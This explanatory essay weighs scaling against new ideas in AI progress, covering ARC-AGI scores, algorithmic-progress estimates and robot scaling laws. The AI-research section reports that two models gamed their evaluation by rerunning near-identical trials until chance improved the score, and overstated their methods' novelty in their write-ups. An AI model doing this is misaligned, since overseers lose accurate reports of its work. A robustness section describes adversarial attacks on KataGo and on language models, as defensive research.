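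This explains why jumps can happen but doesn't help much in predicting them, because that requires knowing in advance which tokens matter for which tasks. A model could lower L by learning more football results or by learning to follow a long argument, and the formula doesn't distinguish the two.

A more serious limitation for robotics is that the law describes error only on text similar to the training text. Low error on familiar cases is weak evidence of low error on unfamiliar ones, as it was for the networks that gave driving directions in New York. Researchers therefore need to test unfamiliar cases separately.

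### Puzzles made to be unfamiliar

The best-known attempt at such a test is ARC-AGI, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 by 30 cells, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules rely only on basic ideas, such as objects and symmetry. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising past puzzles shouldn't help.

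For years, larger language models made little progress on the original ARC puzzles. Scores rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, as Chollet noted when he announced the results of OpenAI's o3 in December 2024. o3, which OpenAI had trained by RL to reason at length before it answered, scored 76%. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's account of its latest test, says that models without such reasoning still did poorly on the original puzzles in March 2026. It concludes that they can only retrieve and blend patterns from their training data. Low scores on one kind of puzzle can't support a claim that strong, but the scores do count against the strict reading of "scaling alone", because years of scaling the same recipe raised them less than one change to it did.

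The foundation released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. People take about five minutes on an average puzzle, compared with half a minute for the original set. In May, Chollet and colleagues reported that o3 had scored 3%. By December the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, had reached 37.6%, and a system that repeatedly revised Gemini 3 Pro's answers had reached 54%, according to ARC Prize. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

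*ARC Prize 2024* (2024) said that "New ideas are still needed to build AGI" (artificial general intelligence), and cited the unclaimed grand prize as evidence. Two years later, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that four teams had passed the 85% threshold with systems that run offline. Whether the 2024 claim proved right depends on whether long reasoning and repeated revision count as new ideas.

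### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, is closer to the problem of the stranger's kitchen. It consists of small games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player has up to five keys and an undo button, and can sometimes click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to find out what the keys do, guess what counts as winning, and plan. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Most of them are private, and the designers deliberately made these unlike the public examples.

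The score depends on how quickly a player learns. For each level, the foundation divides the number of moves a typical successful person needed by the number the model used, then squares the result. A model that takes twice as many moves as the person gets 25%. Later levels carry more weight, so in a game with five levels, a model that matched people on the first level and then got stuck would score 6.7%.

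The foundation says people can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and it qualified if at least two completed it, so an average person would not complete every game.

In March the best model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, which means models rarely played even the easy opening levels well. The best verified score was 7.78% when GPT-5.6 Sol was released in July (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% soon afterwards (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

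| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – | *ARC-AGI-3* |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – | Zeng and colleagues |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – | The Decoder |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | Faisal |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – | Faisal |

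GPT-6 Astra also learned quickly. On the adapted setup, it used fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize says it had expected people to stay ahead on this measure. The result is evidence against Sutskever's claim that models generalise far worse than people, at least for games like these. Astra had an enormous amount of pretraining, but a person also brings decades of experience to the test.

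### What changed between the models

Scores depend heavily on the test setup. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and compresses older parts of the record when the record gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same two changes for GPT-5.6 Sol, which reached 38.3% with them.

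The software around Astra seems to explain its near-perfect score only partly, though Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, gives it the credit. GPT-5.6 Sol had both features and still failed at most of what Astra could do, and Astra's score on the standard setup was about eight times Sol's. Remembering what one was thinking a moment ago is also hardly a trick, since a household robot would need to do it too, and it would count as routine engineering under the middle reading.

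Other setups contain much more human help. Zeng and colleagues built software that has a model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and plan with it. Claude models scored about 99% on the public games this way, with no change to their parameters. However, a stronger model retried the games with low scores, and the public games are easier and open for anyone to study. The foundation found that such software can fail to transfer. With software that researchers had developed on a few public games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

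More reasoning also helped, though mainly when memory was poor. On the standard setup, Astra's score rose from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum, but the rise wasn't consistent, since it scored 35.2% with reasoning effort set to none. On the adapted setup, it scored at least 96.7% at every level of effort. The best run cost ARC Prize about $19,000, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games, compared with about $13 for a person's attempt.

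Size is harder to separate from RL. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" without giving amounts. Size is clearly not essential for the older grid puzzles. Faisal reports that a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, more than ten times o3's score on that test the year before. But such a network can't do anything else.

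Practice on similar puzzles may explain some of the progress. The foundation noticed that Gemini 3, while solving a grid of numbers, referred to the colours that ARC-AGI assigns to those numbers, although nobody had told it about them. A developer can generate millions of puzzles in the same style, have a model solve them, and train it on the solutions that pass a check. The model would then be familiar with the kind of puzzle in the test, even if it had never seen the test puzzles themselves. The foundation suspects that this happened with the first two versions of ARC-AGI, whether or not anyone intended it. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 make this kind of practice harder but not impossible.

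For robotics, the most important difference is that the games wait for the player to move, respond to each key the same way under the same conditions, and show the player exactly what is on the grid. ARC Prize says they don't represent "the complexity and open-endedness of the real world". A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen might infer that a cupboard has a child lock, as Astra might infer how a game works, but still fumble the latch.

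Gary Marcus drew a different lesson from the notes Astra wrote itself while it played, which recorded objects, rules and plans in a compact, code-like shorthand. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" to see an OpenAI product build symbolic models of the world, which he has long said AI needs. Symbols may be useful, as he says, but if a network learned to write them through training, that would be a success for scaling under the broad reading. OpenAI has not published enough about Astra for outsiders to know how it came to write these notes.

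### Mathematics

AI's mathematical results in 2026 are more impressive than any puzzle score, and their novelty doesn't depend on a test designer's judgment. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks of points and lines. Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI produced a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids. Nobody could have put these proofs in the training data, so they are strong evidence that large networks can go well beyond what people have shown them.

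Mathematics also suits RL unusually well, because a program or an expert can check a proof. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that today's reasoning models do well where they have broad knowledge of a field and an exact way to check answers. Mowshowitz describes something similar in GPT-6.2 Astra, which solves extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what the user wanted. Tidying a living room depends heavily on working out what the user wants. One ability also revealed surprisingly little about another. OpenAI says it was "puzzled" that a model capable of settling an old conjecture did so badly at small puzzle games, until it changed the setup.

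### Superhuman play with a hole in it

High average performance can hide serious weaknesses. A clear example is KataGo, a program for the board game Go that learned mainly by playing against itself and is much stronger than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. That program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

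The attacker won by trapping KataGo's stones rather than by playing good Go. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones around some of the attacker's own, then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. The attack also worked on other leading Go programs.

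In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tried to fix the problem. They tested a version of KataGo that had practised on positions from the attack, another that had trained against a series of new attackers, and a third with a different network architecture. Some resisted the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three, usually with another variation on the ring.

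Such ring-shaped groups are rare in ordinary play, so millions more games of self-play would provide few lessons about them. That is a problem for the strict reading, but it is less clear how much it matters for household robots, which don't face an opponent looking for their weaknesses. A robot would come across its blind spots by accident, perhaps rarely. But KataGo's developers didn't know about this weakness despite years of superhuman results, and anyone selling a robot would want to know about similar weaknesses before a customer finds them.

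### Does robustness grow with size?

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), Nikolaus Howe, Ian McKenzie and colleagues tested whether larger language models are harder to fool. They attacked models of many sizes on classification tasks, such as recognising spam, by adding text designed to cause mistakes. Larger models were not consistently more robust without training against such attacks. When trained against them, larger models needed fewer examples to become robust but used more compute. Attackers who used more compute also succeeded more often. Extrapolating from their results, the researchers thought defenders of large models might eventually gain the advantage.

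Extra thinking time gave more encouraging results. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), by Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI, reports that many kinds of attack succeeded less often when the company's early reasoning models thought for longer. Some attacks almost never succeeded, although the models had no special training against them. There were important exceptions, and a robot often has no time to think for longer.

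Image recognition is closer to an ordinary change of surroundings than these experiments, in which somebody deliberately looks for weaknesses. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. It matched an older network's accuracy of 76% on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, although only the older network had trained on ImageNet. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects at odd angles and in unexpected rooms, CLIP scored 72% and the older network 33%.

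CLIP differed from the older network in several ways, so Alex Fang and colleagues tried to isolate the cause of its robustness in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (2022). They varied the source of the images, the amount of data, the use of captions and the training objective. The variety of the training images accounted for most of the gain, and the other factors contributed little or nothing. A network trained on ImageNet photographs with captions, in the style of CLIP, was about as fragile as networks trained on ImageNet in the usual way.

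Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues then studied how the variety helps. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2025), they sorted a huge collection of web images into photographs and renditions, such as drawings and paintings, and trained separate CLIP models on each kind. Models that had seen only photographs did much worse on renditions than models trained on the full mixture. Much of CLIP's apparent ability to handle new styles therefore came from having seen those styles in training. If robots learn in the same way, recordings from many kinds of kitchen should make them much more robust in a new kitchen, but mostly to the extent that it resembles one already recorded.

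## How much past progress came from compute and how much from ideas

A new language model usually has more parameters than the last one, more and better data, and several new training methods, so it's hard to tell from its scores how much each change contributed. To separate the contributions, researchers estimate how much computation a better method saves.

### Effective compute

Suppose a model needs 10²¹ arithmetic operations of training to reach some level of error with an old method, but only 2.5 × 10²⁰ with a new one. The new method has a *compute-equivalent gain* of 4. If the developer also spends ten times as much computation as before, *effective compute* grows by a factor of 4 × 10 = 40, because the old method would have needed 40 times the original computation to do as well. Since the factors multiply, researchers usually use logarithms to divide the credit. Here the extra computation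 accounts for log 10 / log 40 ≈ 62% of the growth and the method for the other 38%.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied this idea to about 230 models from 2012 to 2023. They started from the Chinchilla formula and replaced the number of parameters N and of training tokens D with effective amounts that grow over time:

N_eff = N · e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D · e^(b(Y − Y₀)).

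Y is a model's publication date, Y₀ is a reference date, and a and b are the rates at which methods improve. The researchers chose the rates that best fit the models' errors on standard collections of text. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. From 2014 to 2023, this reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 22,000. Actual compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so it accounts for about 58% of the growth in effective compute. In a different calculation, based on how much each factor reduced the error, scale accounted for 60–95% of the improvement.

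In that calculation, better methods accounted for 19% of the improvement between a 2012 recurrent network and GPT-3, and nearly all of that 19% came from better use of data rather than better use of parameters. However, the study can't distinguish better use of data from better data. If the gain did come from better use, it would be encouraging for robotics, where recordings are scarcer than computation.

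The figure of 22,000 is an extrapolation. No two models in the collection differ in efficiency by nearly that much, and new methods tended to appear alongside increases in compute, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate.

### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce the gain by experiment. They replaced one modern feature at a time with an older version in a small transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and measured how much more computation the network needed to reach the same error. Most features gave less than a twofold gain. All the changes they tested, including the switch from older recurrent networks, gave a combined gain of 7.9-fold, compared with 21.7-fold if the separate gains are multiplied. Even with published estimates for changes they couldn't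 test, the total stayed below 100-fold.

They then trained networks of several sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and found that most of the gains did not depend on scale. The exception was the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, a standard recurrent network before 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly high error, but 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

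A gap like this appears when error falls faster with compute under one method than under another. Suppose the avoidable error is a/C^p under the old method and b/C^q under the new one, with q larger than p. The gain is the old method's compute divided by the new method's at the same error, and it grows in proportion to C^(1 − p/q), where C is the old method's compute. If p were 0.08 and q were 0.10, a hundred times more compute would make the gain 100^0.2 ≈ 2.5 times larger, without further ideas.

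The fitted curves, extended to 2023 budgets, give a 352-fold gain for the transformer. The Chinchilla correction to Kaplan's advice on model size and data contributes a factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes 2.6. Multiplied together, these make about 3,360, and the transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of its logarithm. Reaching 22,000 would take a further factor of 6.5, which Gundlach and colleagues think could come from better data, many small innovations or errors in their curves.

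Dividing the credit between compute and ideas is therefore partly artificial. One architecture accounts for 72% of the total on the logarithmic scale, yet most of its value appeared only because compute budgets grew. The result also depends on the baseline. The advantage of a *mixture of experts*, a transformer that uses only some of its parameters for each token, seems to grow by 63% a year when measured against the LSTM as budgets rise, but it stays at a factor of about 2 when measured against an ordinary transformer.

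If the researchers used the usual 20 tokens per parameter, their largest transformer took about 10¹⁷ operations, and the 2023 figure extrapolates to more than 100,000 times that. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction still supplied most of the total when the researchers made the difference between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller. But nobody has tuned large LSTMs as carefully as large transformers, so the estimated gap between them could be too big. Ho and colleagues, whose main model didn't let the gain grow with compute, put the transformer's gain at only about 7 times, with an interval from 3 to 46.

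### Newer estimates

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, then tested them on fairly easy questions. Better data gave a gain of 12.0 and better recipes gave 3.7. However, the earliest recipe was GPT-2's, which already used a transformer, so the comparison leaves out the largest change that Gundlach's group found. Patel and Han also think that model research mattered mainly because it made very large training runs possible, which a trial with small models can't measure.

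Other estimates disagree widely, largely because they measure different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* holds data and model size fixed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) includes post-training (the training after pretraining) and, for each level of ability, compares only the models that reached it with the least compute. Aigazine's *Epoch AI shows 21400 efficiency gains driven by compute scaling* reports that Epoch AI's 2026 analysis puts the gain from software at close to 10× a year, with substantial uncertainty.

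| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Fixed data and model size | 1.6 |
| Patel and Han | Recipes and data, small models, 2019–2025 | 1.9 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.1 |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.8 |
| Epoch AI, as Aigazine reports it | Software | about 10 |
| MIRI | Pretraining and post-training, 2023–2025 | 16–60 |

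The compute used to train notable models has historically grown about 4.1 times a year. If better methods added a yearly gain of 1.6 times, they would account for a quarter of the combined progress; if they added 60 times, they would account for nearly three quarters. The highest estimates may also overstate the contribution of new ideas, because developers who start later can train on a stronger model's outputs and reach its level with less compute. I would not base an argument about scaling on any one of these estimates. It is more informative to examine what would have been lost without particular changes.

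### From recurrent networks to transformers

A recurrent network reads a passage one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary. In a transformer, each position draws information directly from all the earlier ones, and learned weights determine how much it takes from each. A transformer can also process every position in the passage at once during training, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel.

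This is a new architecture, so it counts as a conceptual advance under the strict and middle readings. Under the broad reading it is still scaling, because gradient descent trains both kinds of network.

The LSTM's error was still falling in the experiments, so with more compute it might eventually have matched the transformer. If compute budgets grow 4.1 times a year, they would make up a gain of 7 in about a year and a half and a gain of 352 in a little over four years. The supply of text might have been a harder limit. If developers had split the extra compute equally between model size and data, an LSTM with 352 times the compute would have needed about 19 times as many tokens. Matching a transformer trained on 16 trillion tokens would then have taken all of the roughly 300 trillion tokens of good text that Epoch AI thinks exist. A field with far less data, such as robotics, would run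 out much sooner.

The Chinchilla correction, by contrast, changed only the balance between parameters and data. It therefore counts as scaling even under the strict reading, although someone still had to discover it.

### RL on problems with checkable answers

In a common form of this training, a language model attempts each problem several times and a program marks every attempt 1 or 0. Training then moves the parameters in the direction

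Σ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇ log p(yᵢ),

where yᵢ is an attempt, rᵢ is its mark, r̄ is the average mark and p(yᵢ) is the probability the model gave to that attempt. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has a weight of +0.75 and each failure −0.25, so the model becomes more likely to repeat what worked. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing.

RL therefore needs a model that already succeeds occasionally. A model that solves a problem one time in ten has a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, but one that solves it one time in a million has a chance of about 1 in 125,000. RL is decades old, but it was of little use for hard mathematics until pretraining produced models good enough to learn from it.

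This training counts as a conceptual advance on the broad reading but not on the strict one. The middle reading is harder to judge. Checkable problems are a new source of data and reinforcement learning was not a new principle, but learning from success differs from the principle used to train these models until then. On balance, it seems to be a conceptual advance on the middle reading too.

Pretraining error does not capture gains from reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining error but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The studies that separate the contributions of compute and ideas using data only up to 2023 leave out this source of progress.

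Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o would have needed around ten times as much pretraining compute to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on hard science and mathematics questions. That is about 20 months of growth at the historical rate. The estimate combines the effects of reinforcement learning and the long reasoning it encouraged. It also depends on the test, since years of larger models had barely raised scores on the original ARC puzzles before o3.

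### Reasoning at length before answering

A transformer does a fixed amount of calculation for each token it produces. Writing out intermediate steps lets it do more calculation before it answers, and each step can build on the ones before. Asking a model to write out its steps changes neither its architecture nor its training, so this fits even the strict reading if extra computation during use counts as scaling. Software that manages long reasoning fits the middle reading. Training a model by RL to reason well belongs with the RL case above.

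The alternative was more pretraining. For a model the size of Chinchilla, ten times as much pretraining would take an extra 5.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so an extra 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take 1.4 × 10¹⁵. Reasoning would use less compute in total until the model had given nearly four billion such answers. For a robot, reasoning also adds delay, which more money can't always remove.

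### Can scaled models supply the missing ideas?

A conceptual advance, as defined earlier, is something that more resources would not have supplied. If a larger language model invented the learning principle that robots lack, that principle would not count as a conceptual advance, because more resources would have supplied it. The robot would still use a method that the strict and middle readings exclude, but waiting for scale would have been a reasonable plan.

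Epoch AI tested this directly in October 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, without internet access, to invent a post-training method that beat a strong existing one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The test compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method invented by humans that neither model had seen. Ordinary RL gives each attempt a single score, while SDPO also uses written feedback, such as an error message from a failed program, to work out which parts of the attempt to change (*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*).

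Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement by a generous assessment, but its method made training much slower. At equal training time it achieved 15%, apparently by copying known methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until random variation produced a better score, and both overstated in their write-ups how new and useful their methods were.

Implementing ideas was evidently a bottleneck, as well as coming up with them. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, got the best result by partly rebuilding the method, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results.

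The trial used only one human method, which was a published success. Many human projects fail and go unpublished, so a typical team of researchers might also have scored badly. Small budgets are another problem because, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, a method could look useless in small experiments and still outperform the alternatives at large scale. An AI researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours would discard such a method.

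*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result with more open-ended work. It tested frontier agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers, giving them six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question. Two papers are a small sample, and authors may be hard on an approach that differs from their own.

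AI systems do better when they can improve a single number through many small trials. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an agent that tried about 700 changes to a small language model's training program in two days. About 20 of them helped, and together they cut training time by around 11%. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable 5 beat the best known time for training an image classifier to 94% accuracy. When Prime Intellect had several 2026 models search for better training methods without the internet, the winning ingredients all resembled published ones. The gains are usually modest, with occasional exceptions. In *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent once beat a method from a leading conference, but not reliably.

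Much of the history above consists of this sort of incremental work. Patel and Han cite AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's view that automated researchers could find many improvements in training data just by testing them. Anthropic says that Claude can now do the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. Automating this work would supply most of the progress that the middle reading allows, but not another advance like the transformer.

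People who work with AI may find ideas faster even if AI cannot find them alone. For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked people to speed up a training program with help from either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The task again had a clear number to improve.

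METR also spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic. It found that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative (METR, 2026, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*).

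Large-scale RL, rather than help from coding agents, could plausibly explain Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025. The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models had a similar speed-up in 2024. They began to improve about twice as fast when reasoning models arrived, at a time when coding agents were too weak to help much. Anthropic may have gotten the same benefit from RL a year later.

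OpenAI's own figures have prompted a similar dispute. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the company's pretraining error has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests an ordinary cause, which is that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. If that is right, the jump required both compute and human ideas.

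## Scaling laws measured on robots

Developers can test a language model on new text automatically, but to test a robot, somebody has to set out the objects, watch each attempt and put everything back. Scaling laws for robots therefore rest on far fewer measurements. Studies also vary different inputs, such as the number of demonstrations, homes, hours or parameters, and measure different outcomes, such as next-action error, a tester's score or the share of attempts that fail.

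Most of the fitted curves have roughly the form

F = kD^(−a),

where F is the failure rate or error, D is the amount of data, k is a constant and a sets how quickly failures fall. If a is 0.5, doubling the data removes 29% of failures. If a is 0.3, it removes 19%.

### Variety and repetition

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2024) is an early and unusually thorough study of which data most help a robot work in a place it has never seen. People recorded demonstrations with a hand-held gripper that carries a camera, which is easy to take from building to building because no robot is needed. The two main tasks were pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad.

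For each task, the researchers recorded 32 objects in one place, one object in 32 places, and 32 places that each had its own object, with 120 demonstrations per object or place. They then trained separate models on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of these, using between a small fraction and all of the demonstrations. They tested each model on eight unfamiliar objects or places, five times each. The project took over 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 trials on real robots.

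Adding places kept improving the scores, even when the total number of demonstrations stayed the same. Adding demonstrations in each place soon stopped helping, and models trained on half of the demonstrations did about as well as models trained on all of them. New objects were easier for the models than new places. Eight training objects were enough for a score above 0.8 out of 1 on unfamiliar objects, and 32 were enough for 0.9.

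The researchers recommend collecting 50 demonstrations in each of about 32 places, with a different object in each place. Four people followed this recipe for two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers, and collected the data in one afternoon. The resulting models succeeded about 90% of the time in eight new places.

For a single chore, this is good evidence for scaling even on the strict reading, because the network, the objective and the recording device stayed the same. But each model could do only one task, and Lin and colleagues thought that generalising to new tasks would take data from thousands of tasks. Each model also had only 40 trials, and a robot that succeeds in 36 of 40 independent attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from about 77% to 96%.

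Variety in robot bodies seems to help in the same way. In *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025), Bo Ai and colleagues generated about 1,000 simulated bodies with different shapes, limbs and joints, and trained walking controllers on random subsets of them. Controllers trained on more bodies did better on new ones, and adding bodies helped much more than adding data from the same bodies. The best controller also worked on two real robots, one four-legged and one humanoid, with no training on either. Walking is a favourable case, though, because a simulator can easily generate new bodies and the robot doesn't have to handle objects.

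### Slower progress in unfamiliar conditions

Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, looked for scaling results in 327 papers on robots that use large models and found them in only 13%. To each set of results with at least three data points, they fitted a curve in which failures fall towards a constant that more data would not remove. The average exponent for data was 0.276.

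The average exponent was 0.389 for familiar tasks but only 0.155 for unfamiliar ones. If we ignore the constant, halving the failures would take about 6 times as much data for familiar tasks and about 87 times as much for unfamiliar ones. If this is right, a developer who measures progress on familiar tasks will badly underestimate the data a robot needs to work in a stranger's kitchen.

The size of the gap is uncertain. It was estimated from 15 results for familiar tasks and 27 for unfamiliar ones. When Sartor and Thompson left out the results that fitted their curve poorly, the exponent for unfamiliar tasks rose to 0.215, which would mean 25 times as much data instead of 87 times. Many of the studies had only two or three data points, and a curve with three adjustable constants can usually pass through three points exactly, so a close fit is weak evidence that the curve has the right shape.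 The analysis also kept only exponents between 0 and 1, which would exclude any study where more data made a robot worse.

The paper describes robot performance as improving faster with scale than language performance, but it compares robots' failure rates with language models' prediction error. The Chinchilla formula shows that no model can eliminate the larger part of the prediction error on text, so the scaling exponents for robots and language are not comparable.

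Lin's group found exponents between 0.446 and 0.844, much higher than the average for unfamiliar tasks. A likely reason is that they counted places and objects, whereas most of the studies in the meta-analysis counted demonstrations, and another demonstration in the same kitchen helps less than one in a different kitchen.

### Larger models and larger datasets

These studies mostly used small datasets. In November 2025, Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported results from 270,000 hours of physical work recorded in thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. The company trained models of several sizes and measured their error in predicting the next action on a long task left out of the training data.

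The models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving early, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. Generalist AI calls the stall *ossification*, meaning that the network no longer absorbs new data, and describes the difference between the smaller and larger models as a "phase transition". Researchers had previously seen ossification in language models with only around 10 million parameters. The company suggests that physical skill requires a much larger network than language does, as one might expect from Moravec's paradox.

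There may be no sudden threshold in model size. Under a formula like Chinchilla's, the loss of any network of fixed size approaches a limit as its data grow, and the limit is higher for a smaller network. The three sizes tested, two of them nearly equal, are too few to distinguish a threshold from a smooth curve. The stall still matters in practice, because someone who had tested only the small model might have concluded that more data were useless.

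The company then took models pretrained on different amounts of data and trained each of them further on 16 sets of tasks, including building with Lego, packing fast food and handling clothes. More pretraining lowered the next-action error on all 16. The curve it fitted was

L(D) = (D_c/D)^a,

where L is the error after the further training, D is the number of recorded movement sequences in pretraining, and D_c and a are constants fitted for each set of tasks. On a graph with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with slope −a. Generalist AI uses it to estimate the error that a billion sequences would give on clothes handling, and how much task-specific data a customer could save through more pretraining.

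Unlike Chinchilla's formula, this one has no constant E for error that can't be removed, so it predicts that the error will approach zero as the data grow. But if two people would hang up the same shirt in slightly different ways, some error will always remain, and the curve must eventually level off above zero. The company's curve may be accurate over the range it measured and still predict too little error at a billion sequences.

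Generalist AI also tested some of the models on real robots in blind comparisons. With only 5.6 hours of recordings for the task, models with more pretraining succeeded more often. The best results, up to 99% in certain cases, came from combining the full pretraining data with more than 550 hours of recordings for the task. Different people collected the pretraining and task data in entirely different places, so the gains can't come from overlap between the two. Because the robots that reached 99% had so much data for the task, that result is better evidence about reliability than about how robots would perform in unfamiliar homes.

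The nearest thing to an outside check is *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (July 2026), which describes a VLA that the electronics company Xiaomi pretrained on more than 100,000 hours of recordings from hand-held grippers. The scaling experiments used only about 20,000 of those hours because of the cost of computation. The researchers pretrained versions of the model on an eighth, a quarter, half or all of the 20,000 hours, then gave each version the same further training on robot data. They tested each version on four chores from its training, using new objects in new places.

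| Pretraining recordings | Model size (parameters) | Success in new places |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 billion | 26% |
| 2,500 hours | 5.1 billion | 53% |
| 10,000 hours | 5.1 billion | 69% |
| 20,000 hours | 5.1 billion | 75% |
| 20,000 hours | 2.6 billion | 61% |
| 20,000 hours | 10.5 billion | 79% |

This is some of the best evidence for scaling in robotics, because it measures success on real robots in new places while changing one thing at a time. The failure rate fell from 47% to 25% between 2,500 and 20,000 hours, an exponent of about 0.3. At that rate, the full 100,000 hours would bring success to about 85%. Xiaomi has said it will release the model, so outsiders may be able to test this.

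The smallest model improved less than the others but did not obviously stall, and the researchers concluded that data limited performance more than model size did. This is compatible with GEN-0, since a small network may ossify only after far more than 20,000 hours of data. Some of the differences in the table could also be due to chance. On the shoe-tidying task, the three model sizes succeeded 58%, 75% and 92% of the time, and those percentages could come from as few as 12 attempts each.

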